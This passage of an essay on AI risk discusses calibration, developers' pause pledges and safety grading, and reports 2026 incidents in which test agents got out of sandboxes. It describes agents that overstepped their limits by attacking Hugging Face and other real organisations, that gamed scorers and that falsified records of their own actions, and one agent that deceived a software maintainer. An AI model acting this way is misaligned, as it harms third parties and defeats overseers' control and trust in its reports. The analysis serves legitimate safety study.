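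Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no known mechanism links dropping a pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper and find that even if their argument has a 90% chance of being wrong, a reported risk of one in a billion should rise to about one in ten million.

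The formula's main weakness is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what this number is for the collider. For AI, most of the dispute is about this number. Someone who thinks a failed safeguard would only briefly embarrass the developer will put it close to zero, while someone who expects the system to escape and gather power will put it close to one. The two sides can't settle this disagreement with the formula, but they can use it to see which number they disagree about.

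### Castle Bravo

The standard example of a flawed model is Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers at the Los Alamos laboratory were leading scientists who knew the experiment was dangerous. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the physics but neglected the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that turned out to supply much of the energy.

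In *Castle Bravo revisited*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) calls the test "a cautionary tale about hubris and incompetence". But he doubts that anyone simply forgot the lithium-7. Los Alamos had already planned to test it as a fuel and did not expect it to burn well.

Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* that on 18 February Los Alamos gave the test's scientific leaders an upper limit of 15 megatons, which was not the expected yield but should be allowed for in safety planning. One of those leaders, William Ogle, used an even higher limit of his own to set the distances for aircraft, which may have saved the crews' lives. They add that the islands would have received fallout even if the bomb had performed as designed, since a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of similar height. Kunkle worked for Los Alamos and Ristvet for a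 US defence agency, so both had some reason to defend the people involved, but their account rests on messages sent before the explosion.

On this evidence, the designers were better calibrated about the yield than the legend suggests. They gave a best guess and a range, and the result fell at the edge of the range. The planning for fallout was much worse. The winds at the important heights differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees in the wrong direction, well within the normal error of such forecasts. So the islanders were safe only if the forecast was better than usual. Many planners also believed that an earlier hydrogen bomb, tested in 1952, had caused very little fallout. Wellerstein explains that its fallout had blown over the open sea, while the monitoring seems to have covered only islands.

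AI developers could easily repeat this last mistake. A company that monitors its agents only inside the test environment may conclude that they never misbehave outside it.

### One optimist is enough

Even if every developer were well calibrated on average, the industry as a whole could still act too boldly, because it takes only one developer to think a harmful action is a good idea. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not.

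Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem. Several actors can each take a step that will affect everyone, and each wants to take it only if it will do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful, and each of *N* actors has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe, the probability that at least one takes it is

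1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five actors each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 20 actors, it is 88%. This can happen even if no actor is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each actor should become less willing to act alone. The actors could share their evidence, vote, or leave the decision to someone they all accept. An actor who can't consult anyone should imagine that the others have all decided against the step, since its own decision makes a difference only in that case, and ask whether the step still looks good. In one of their models, two actors should each go ahead only if the estimated benefit is at least 0.54 times the typical error in such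 estimates. With four actors, the estimated benefit should be at least as large as the typical error.

AI companies fit the model imperfectly. They read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are not independent. If all five companies made the same errors, the chance that at least one of them took the harmful step would fall back to 10%, but in those cases all five would take it. The model also leaves out the money they stand to make. A company racing its rivals might take a dangerous step even with a better estimate of the danger, because it expects a rival to take the step anyway.

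The same arithmetic applies when cooperation requires everyone to agree. Bostrom and colleagues note that one refusal can block a treaty that every signatory must ratify. If a worthwhile pause requires five companies to join, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the pause has a 41% chance of failing.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, objects that people who act without permission have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Whistleblowers and reformers, for example, usually act before most people agree with them. The objection is strong when others can undo a mistake but weaker when nobody can, because many successful experiments do not help if one failure makes further experiments impossible.

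### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that seemed designed to protect the company from its own optimism. The policy set levels of capability and the safeguards that each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The decision to stop would depend on a threshold written in advance rather than on how confident the company felt at the time.

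Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. In a blog post quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new approach was more flexible than being tied to the mast.

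The image comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes were useful because they held when he wanted to be free, and critics made a similar point about the pledge. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any AI company worthless.

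Yet Anthropic's argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it, not on its safeguards being good enough. A company could think its safeguards inadequate and still believe that matters would get worse if it alone stopped. Saying it is more careful than its competitors is a claim about placement, and any developer could make it about itself, so it needs independent support.

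### Grading the companies

The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides some support. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, scoring 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than a C- on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling extremely powerful AI. In the previous edition, from December 2025, all eight companies received Ds and Fs in this category, Fortune (2025) reported.

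So Anthropic may be right that it is more careful than its rivals but wrong about whether it is careful enough. The index also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling its Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. Limits on leaders' power matter for overconfidence because leaders are the people in a company whose certainty most needs a check.

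The index has its own limits. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies, and in 2023 it campaigned for a pause in training the most powerful models. Several of its reviewers are well known for their fears about AI. The reviewers decide for themselves how to weigh the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Most importantly, they grade what companies do and publish, which doesn't directly measure overconfidence. A direct measurement would require comparing what the companies predicted about their models with what the models then did.

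Tests of the models themselves can give a different ranking. The safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often models exploited loopholes to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content they processed. A single grade for a company would hide such a difference. Most public data on model safety still comes from the models' developers.

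### Making the developer argue its case

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting, and regulators of dangerous industries have long relied on them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The developer has to show that a system is safe, instead of the regulator having to show that it is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

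Ord and colleagues' formula applies to safety cases. Suppose a developer argues that a training run has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in 100 if it were, the overall risk is about one in 2,000. Adding a second argument that has a 10% chance of being flawed, for reasons unrelated to the first, would lower the risk to about one in 17,000. For instance, the developer could argue that the model has no tendency to resist control and that it couldn't escape if it tried. Two arguments that both relied on reading the model's written reasoning would help much less, since one failure could invalidate both.

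A case made before training is harder to get right than one made before release, because the developer can't test the model yet and has to extrapolate from smaller ones. New abilities sometimes appear unpredictably. But a case made only before release comes too late for dangers that arise while the company is training the model or using it internally.

Safety cases can also become a ritual. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger partly because everyone assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, after more than 30 years of flying. They were looking for documents to support a conclusion they had already reached. Ord and colleagues suggest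 avoiding this by having a second team try to show that the system is dangerous, and letting the two teams criticise each other repeatedly.

### Have the forecasters done better?

Unlike developers, forecasters often have their answers checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. It asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The participants also underestimated progress on several standard tests of AI, and the institute said in 2026 that recent results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

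One surprise proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance do happen. Several surprises in the same direction are better evidence, but weaker than the same number of independent surprises would be. All these questions depended on how fast AI improved in general, so a forecaster who got that wrong would miss most of them. The errors are clearer evidence of overprecision than of a lasting bias towards caution, because people who expected slow progress could still have left more room for being wrong.

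Underestimating AI's progress is also different from underestimating its danger. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters' record on mathematics contests is a reason to trust their figure somewhat less, but it doesn't show that the experts' figure is right, because AI could advance faster than the superforecasters expected and still be under control.

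Some people give far higher figures. Yampolskiy told an interviewer in 2024 that there was a 99.9% chance of AI destroying humanity within a hundred years. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Allowing for mistakes in the argument lowers such estimates. If there is a 20% chance that Yampolskiy's reasoning is flawed, and the risk would be 10% in that case, the estimate falls from 99.9% to about 82%. That is still terrifying, but to justify 99.9% he would have to be almost certain that his argument contains no mistake, even though nobody has built the system in question.

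Sceptics add that extinction requires a long chain of events. If there are six steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the whole chain is 53% likely. Yudkowsky's side replies that there are many routes to disaster and that safety requires everything to go right. Each side accuses the other of the conjunction fallacy, and who is right depends on how many of the routes are separate.

### Calibration without a track record

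People can't check a forecast of extinction against the results, but they can test the forecaster on other predictions. Ord and colleagues suggest looking for smaller and more common disasters that the same reasoning predicts. A developer that thinks its agents can't escape should be willing to state how often they will leave a test environment or get around a network restriction in the next six months. People can then compare that forecast with the number of failures to judge whether the developer is overconfident. Several failures of this kind happened in 2026. However, a company could predict small failures well and still be wrong about a system far more capable than any it has observed.

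Researchers can test forecasts without knowing the outcome by looking at how the forecasts change over time. A forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she puts the risk at 10%, and an experiment next month is equally likely to bring good or bad news. If bad news would raise her estimate to 16%, good news should lower it to 4%. If she expects to be at 16% whatever happens, she should say 16% now. Someone who has raised an estimate eight times in a row, by similar amounts, was probably starting too low each time. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight rises in a row would happen by chance only once in 256 cases.

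Good calibration about AI risk also means giving a wide range, naming the evidence that would change it, and not treating a guess as a measurement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the risk from AI with the danger that engineers saw in the *Challenger* launch, since neither could be judged from large statistical trials. It argues that when people must choose, and doing nothing is itself a choice, they have to work with rough and disputed estimates.

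How precise a risk estimate needs to be depends on the decision. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% means about 30 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, which is ample reason to pay for independent tests of a developer's safeguards. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 99.9% can agree on those tests, but not on whether to build a superintelligence at all, because the possible benefits might outweigh the lower risk but could not outweigh the higher one.

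## Have AI systems already escaped their developers' control?

Until the summer of 2026, people could check forecasts about AI agents escaping their developers' control mainly against laboratory studies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) graded 19 of these studies on eight properties that could help an AI system escape.

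They judged each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a study measures what it claims to measure. For example, a model that correctly answers questions about its own situation may only have memorised the answers from public test data. Content validity is whether the study covers the whole property, so a test of persuasion that used only short debates would rate poorly on it. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment, when the model is doing real work.

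Three of the researchers independently rated each kind of validity as reasonable, calling for caution, or insufficient, and settled differences by majority vote. A study with any "insufficient" rating counted as speculative. If most of a study's ratings called for caution, it counted as evidence that the property was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its findings. If most were reasonable, the label was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The verdict on each property followed the best evidence, but a property counted as speculative if the studies were evenly split.

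| Property | Studies | Verdict | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: pursuing goals without help | 3 | Weakly plausible | Mostly coding and other technical tasks |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | One study for, one against |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learning a goal that fits training but not real use | 1 | Weakly plausible | The behaviour may have been merely inconsistent |
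| Persuasion: changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Narrow, controlled conditions |
| Reward hacking: scoring well without doing what the designer wanted | 2 | Weakly plausible | Artificial training or prompts |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Staged crises that invited the behaviour |
| Situational awareness: knowing what it is and what is happening to it | 6 | Weakly implausible | Memorised answers can look like knowledge |
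| Strategic deception: creating false beliefs to reach a goal | 7 | Weakly plausible | Prompts often steered models towards deceit |

The studies add up to 25 because some of them bear on more than one property.

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of losing control. Proof that a model could copy itself to another company's servers, for example, would be excellent evidence of that ability but would not show how often the model would do it. Stricter graders would have lowered five of the six "weakly plausible" verdicts to "speculative", leaving only strategic deception at the higher grade.

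Half of the six researchers have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, and they favoured influential studies, which tend to report striking results. Their ties and their choice of studies would probably raise the grades, so the modest verdict is more credible. But it covers only systems available by mid-2025 and leaves out passive loss of control, such as when nurses stop checking a hospital's triage system. The verdict on situational awareness already looks dated, since newer models did much better than chance when Li and colleagues asked them to tell tests from real use.

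No study earned a "reasonable" rating for external validity. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers can't reach that standard for the most dangerous properties, because testing whether a model can spread across the real internet, for example, would require letting it try. In 2026, agents acted against real organisations on the internet outside any planned experiment.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

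In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it gives its public models. It relied on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox.

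The agents got around both barriers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

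Many of these agents had been working on tasks with no solution. They soon found a way to generate the right answers by cheating, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that they were looking for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed.

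Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but took part anyway. One waited until another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as permission. Others called the attack unethical and left. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but investigators rely on the same transcripts.

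OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator-level control of it. The company repaired the service and resumed its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet.

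Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's monitoring picked up suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

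METR's account is only partly independent. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which had the right to remove non-public information from what they published. But METR took no payment, and it says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. The researchers also had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

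### When the simulation was real

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across six of these runs, its model Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests required a model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had both assumed that the test machines had no internet access, and Claude was told this in its instructions, but the machines were connected.

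In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and extracted credentials and several hundred rows of data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site. The software stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos had written that publishing it would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

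The earliest of these incidents was in April. Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. By the time it published, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything, so these break-ins might have stayed hidden for much longer without OpenAI's disclosure.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access to see what a capable attacker could do. For the same reason, it had asked the developers to let it test without their usual misuse filters. AISI had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgment soon enough. It had also thought that models with alignment training did not need instructions to leave real people alone.

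According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, although most of the trouble came from a single sustained effort in which the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless.

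The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. They have found no real-world harm, but note that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert human rather than a technical barrier.

Because AISI had misconfigured some tasks, an agent would conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond what the testers intended. This is only a partial explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", the same danger that Wiener illustrated with "The Monkey's Paw".

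### The Medicare portal

In the June incident in Australia, OpenAI had set the agent to research public spending on medicine, and nobody had asked it to break into anything. A statistics website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, refused one of its requests. The exercise evidently relied on the agent to accept a refusal, but the agent found a way around the restriction and opened files that were not public. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

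The Australian government believes nobody's personal information was exposed, because the site holds aggregate statistics, not patient records. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, early reports suggested the agent might have compromised three other government sites, but officials said it had used only public information there, with authorisation. OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend.

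The break-in happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, while investigating other misbehaviour by its models. The company took another 30 days to tell the government, in an email to a general mailbox. The agency that received the email took five more days to alert the national cybersecurity authority. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts have since revealed delays within the Australian government too.

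### How much control did people lose?

All four events look like deviations, the lowest level on Stix and colleagues' scale, below bounded and strict loss of control. Nobody has published a total cost for any of them, but a few stolen credentials and code repositories cost far less than the $1.4 billion at which bounded loss of control begins. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI could also all stop their agents once they decided to.

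The attack on Hugging Face is the hardest to classify, because the agents came back after OpenAI had thrown them out. They showed some persistence but did fairly little damage, a combination that Stix and colleagues' graph cannot show. For several days nobody at OpenAI was steering the agents or knew what they were doing. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report would not count this as loss of control, since regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The EU's Code of Practice, read literally, would count it, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its models.

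AI systems have escaped their developers' control for days at a time, and the developers have then regained it. These events also fill some of the gaps that Uuk and colleagues found. Reward hacking and deception both appeared without prompting and reached real targets, though still mostly during tests of hacking ability. The accounts contain no good evidence that a model was trying to preserve itself; the agents were trying to finish a task or raise a score.

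### Misconfigured tests or misplaced trust?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That is a fair description of how the runs began, since Claude had been instructed to attack what it had every reason to think was a simulation, but a poor one of what Opus 4.7 did after it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour.

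Other evidence also supports the milder reading. OpenAI later reran the test with the software and instructions that its public models use, and the models' tendency to compromise its infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. The six bad runs Anthropic found were about one in every 23,500. If this is right, the events are good evidence of how companies test hacking ability but much weaker evidence of how models behave for customers. The Medicare case fits this reading least well because the task was ordinary research.

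But when a test is misconfigured, somebody has also trusted a safeguard without checking it. Anthropic and Irregular believed that the machines were offline. AISI believed that alignment training would keep its agents away from strangers. OpenAI had at least tested its sandbox, but not against agents that would pool their discoveries. In each case, people removed other protections because they were confident in the one that remained.

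The two readings agree on most of the facts but lead to different predictions. If a faulty set-up was the only problem, repairing it should have ended the trouble. OpenAI repaired its systems on 5 and 6 July, but the agents found another way out within days, as one would expect if the underlying mistake was to assume that engineers had thought of every route. The evidence for this explanation is weaker in Anthropic's case, because its set-up really had left a way out open, and its newest model stopped by itself, though rather late.

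OpenAI's failure in June was mainly one of human judgement. The security tool worked, and the staff on duty could have ended the run but judged that they didn't need to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The agents' behaviour was active loss of control, but it got as far as it did because of something closer to passive loss of control.

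An investigator who worked on the METR report, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". More warnings came in the following weeks, but the fear is still reasonable. These agents left an enormous trail of messages in plain English, which more capable agents may not do. People also depend on companies to disclose such incidents, and METR admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in next time.

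### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model that had led the attack. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. When the most serious alarms go off, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The staff on duty on 27 June seem to have wanted a reason before stopping the agents, but this rule would have made stopping them the default.

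OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but the company has improved its monitors using what it learned from this attack, so the claim is weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external tests of this kind and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes this more loosely as a temporary halt in training. AISI decided to watch its tests as they run and to make its staff justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

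The first known failure of OpenAI's August precautions came within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a network restriction and consulted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the discovery that agents had probed US government websites during the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI had found the August measures insufficient.

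A few days later, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), it did so because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Withholding a finished model is better evidence of caution than pausing training, because the company loses sales to its rivals and outsiders can hardly observe a pause.

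The August pauses ended within weeks. OpenAI said it would lift the September pause only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the decision to the company. Its researchers' use of agents rose steeply in October, so the pause was either short or narrower than it sounded. By December, Gray Swan's public tracker included results for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI might have trained that model before the pause began, but it had clearly resumed giving outsiders access to its most capable systems.

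## Is talk of godlike AI itself a mistake?

None of the agents that escaped in 2026 was godlike, and a single software maintainer defeated one of them by refusing its code. Some critics, including computer scientists, a science journalist and the Vatican, think that talk of godlike machines is making the situation worse, though for very different reasons.

### Who gains from the word?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, has compared belief in AI to a religion since at least 2010. In "The Myth of AI", a 2014 conversation for Edge, he pointed out that priests have often taken power from people in the name of a god while serving themselves. He feared that engineers could do the same with AI. His example was automatic translation, which depends on huge numbers of sentences already translated by humans. Companies present the result as the machine's own work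 and pay the translators nothing.

In a 2020 paper, Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford called one way of talking about modern AI "enchanted determinism". Promoters describe the technology as magical and impossible to explain, but also as a reliable way to find hidden patterns and predict what people will do. People don't normally trust a method that nobody can explain, but the claim of reliability reassures them, and the claim that it can't be explained shields its predictions from questions. Suppose the vendor of the hospital's triage system tells managers that it finds patterns no doctor can see. That gives the managers a reason to buy the system, and it gives the vendor an excuse when someone asks why an elderly woman came fortieth in the queue.

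The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the criticism to people who fear AI. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "boosters", who promise that AI will solve humanity's problems, and "doomers", who expect it to kill everyone, both advertise its power. Meanwhile, the public hears less about harms that don't require a powerful machine, such as employers using poor software to replace or underpay their staff.

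Philip Ball made a similar complaint in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect magazine in October 2026. The month before, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and posted that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next decade above 10%. Ball was dismayed that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from and assumed the people who make AI must know best. He blames technology companies for cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations the rest of us can't comprehend, and thinks they now believe it themselves.

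He is right to question their expertise. Someone who builds a model learns a lot about how it behaves in tests, but whether AI will cause human extinction also depends on governments, rival companies and systems that don't exist yet. A machine-learning researcher has no special knowledge of most of these.

But the fear is older than the industry. Butler published *Erewhon* in 1872, and Turing and Wiener gave their warnings before any company had a frontier model to sell. Ball himself mentions Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger. Ball's case is weakest where he says the real counter-argument is about how the claims are framed, not how probable they are. A company's commercial interest in the fear is a good reason to check its claims against independent evidence, but studying how it frames them won't show how likely the danger is.

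AI's mystery is partly real, not only a sales technique. Bylieva and Nordmann, in *AI and the Metaphor of the Divine* (2023), note that most people can't explain a mobile phone either, yet they find it ordinary. AI differs because even specialists can't reconstruct how a trained system reaches its decisions, so its air of mystery "has certain grounds". A developer who admits this is telling the truth. Campolo and Crawford's criticism applies when the developer then uses the admission as an excuse, since a company that can't explain its product can still decide where to sell it and when to switch it off.

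The objection is strongest on responsibility. "Agents attacked Hugging Face" and "OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm" are both true of the summer of 2026, but only the second sentence mentions anyone who could have been expected to act differently. Bender and Hanna's doubts about what the systems can do are less convincing now. The agents in that test got out of a sandbox that professional engineers had validated, which would be surprising if the product were mostly hype.

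### Does it matter if the belief resembles a religion?

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books about AI with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The ancient writers felt alienated from a corrupt world and expected God to replace it with a perfect one, in which the faithful would have glorified bodies. Geraci found a similar pattern in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machine intelligence to spread through the universe and people to escape death by copying their minds into computers. He also argued that such promises helped researchers win prestige and funding.

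In a 2024 article, computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres traced the ambition to build AGI through a group of overlapping movements they call TESCREAL, after the movements' initials. The group includes effective altruism, transhumanism (which seeks to overcome human biological limits with technology) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideas from early 20th-century eugenics, and that their followers imagine AGI as either the route to utopia or the cause of extinction.

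Even if all of this history is correct, it doesn't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous, because true and false beliefs can have the same sort of origin. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which is valid regardless of his politics.

Cosmology offers a closer comparison. In 1931, the Belgian physicist and Catholic priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". Critics thought this sounded like Genesis. The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who gave the theory its popular name, the Big Bang, disliked it partly for that reason, and in 1951 Pope Pius XII welcomed it as support for the doctrine of creation. The theory did resemble Genesis, but the resemblance was not evidence about the early universe. Astronomers accepted the theory after 1964, when Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected faint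 radiation left over from the universe's hot beginning.

A resemblance to religion can still be weak evidence against a belief. If people are drawn to stories about the end of the world, they will accept some of them without good reason. Imagine, with invented numbers, that three-quarters of unfounded warnings about global catastrophe sound apocalyptic, along with half of the well-founded ones. A reader who hears an apocalyptic warning should then multiply the odds that it is well founded by

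0.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2/3

If she had thought the chance was 50%, her estimate falls to 40%. The adjustment is small because true warnings about enormous dangers also sound apocalyptic. For example, a description of what a nuclear war would do to Europe would sound much like the Book of Revelation.

The comparison is more useful as a guide to what to check. In 1844, followers of the American preacher William Miller waited for Christ to return on 22 October. When he did not, some concluded that the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could see it. Believers in superintelligence may be reasoning the same way if they treat slow progress as a delay and fast progress as proof. Forecasters can guard against this by saying in advance what result would make them less worried and keeping to it. The same test applies to people who dismiss the danger, since some of them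 have also raised their standard each time a model met it.

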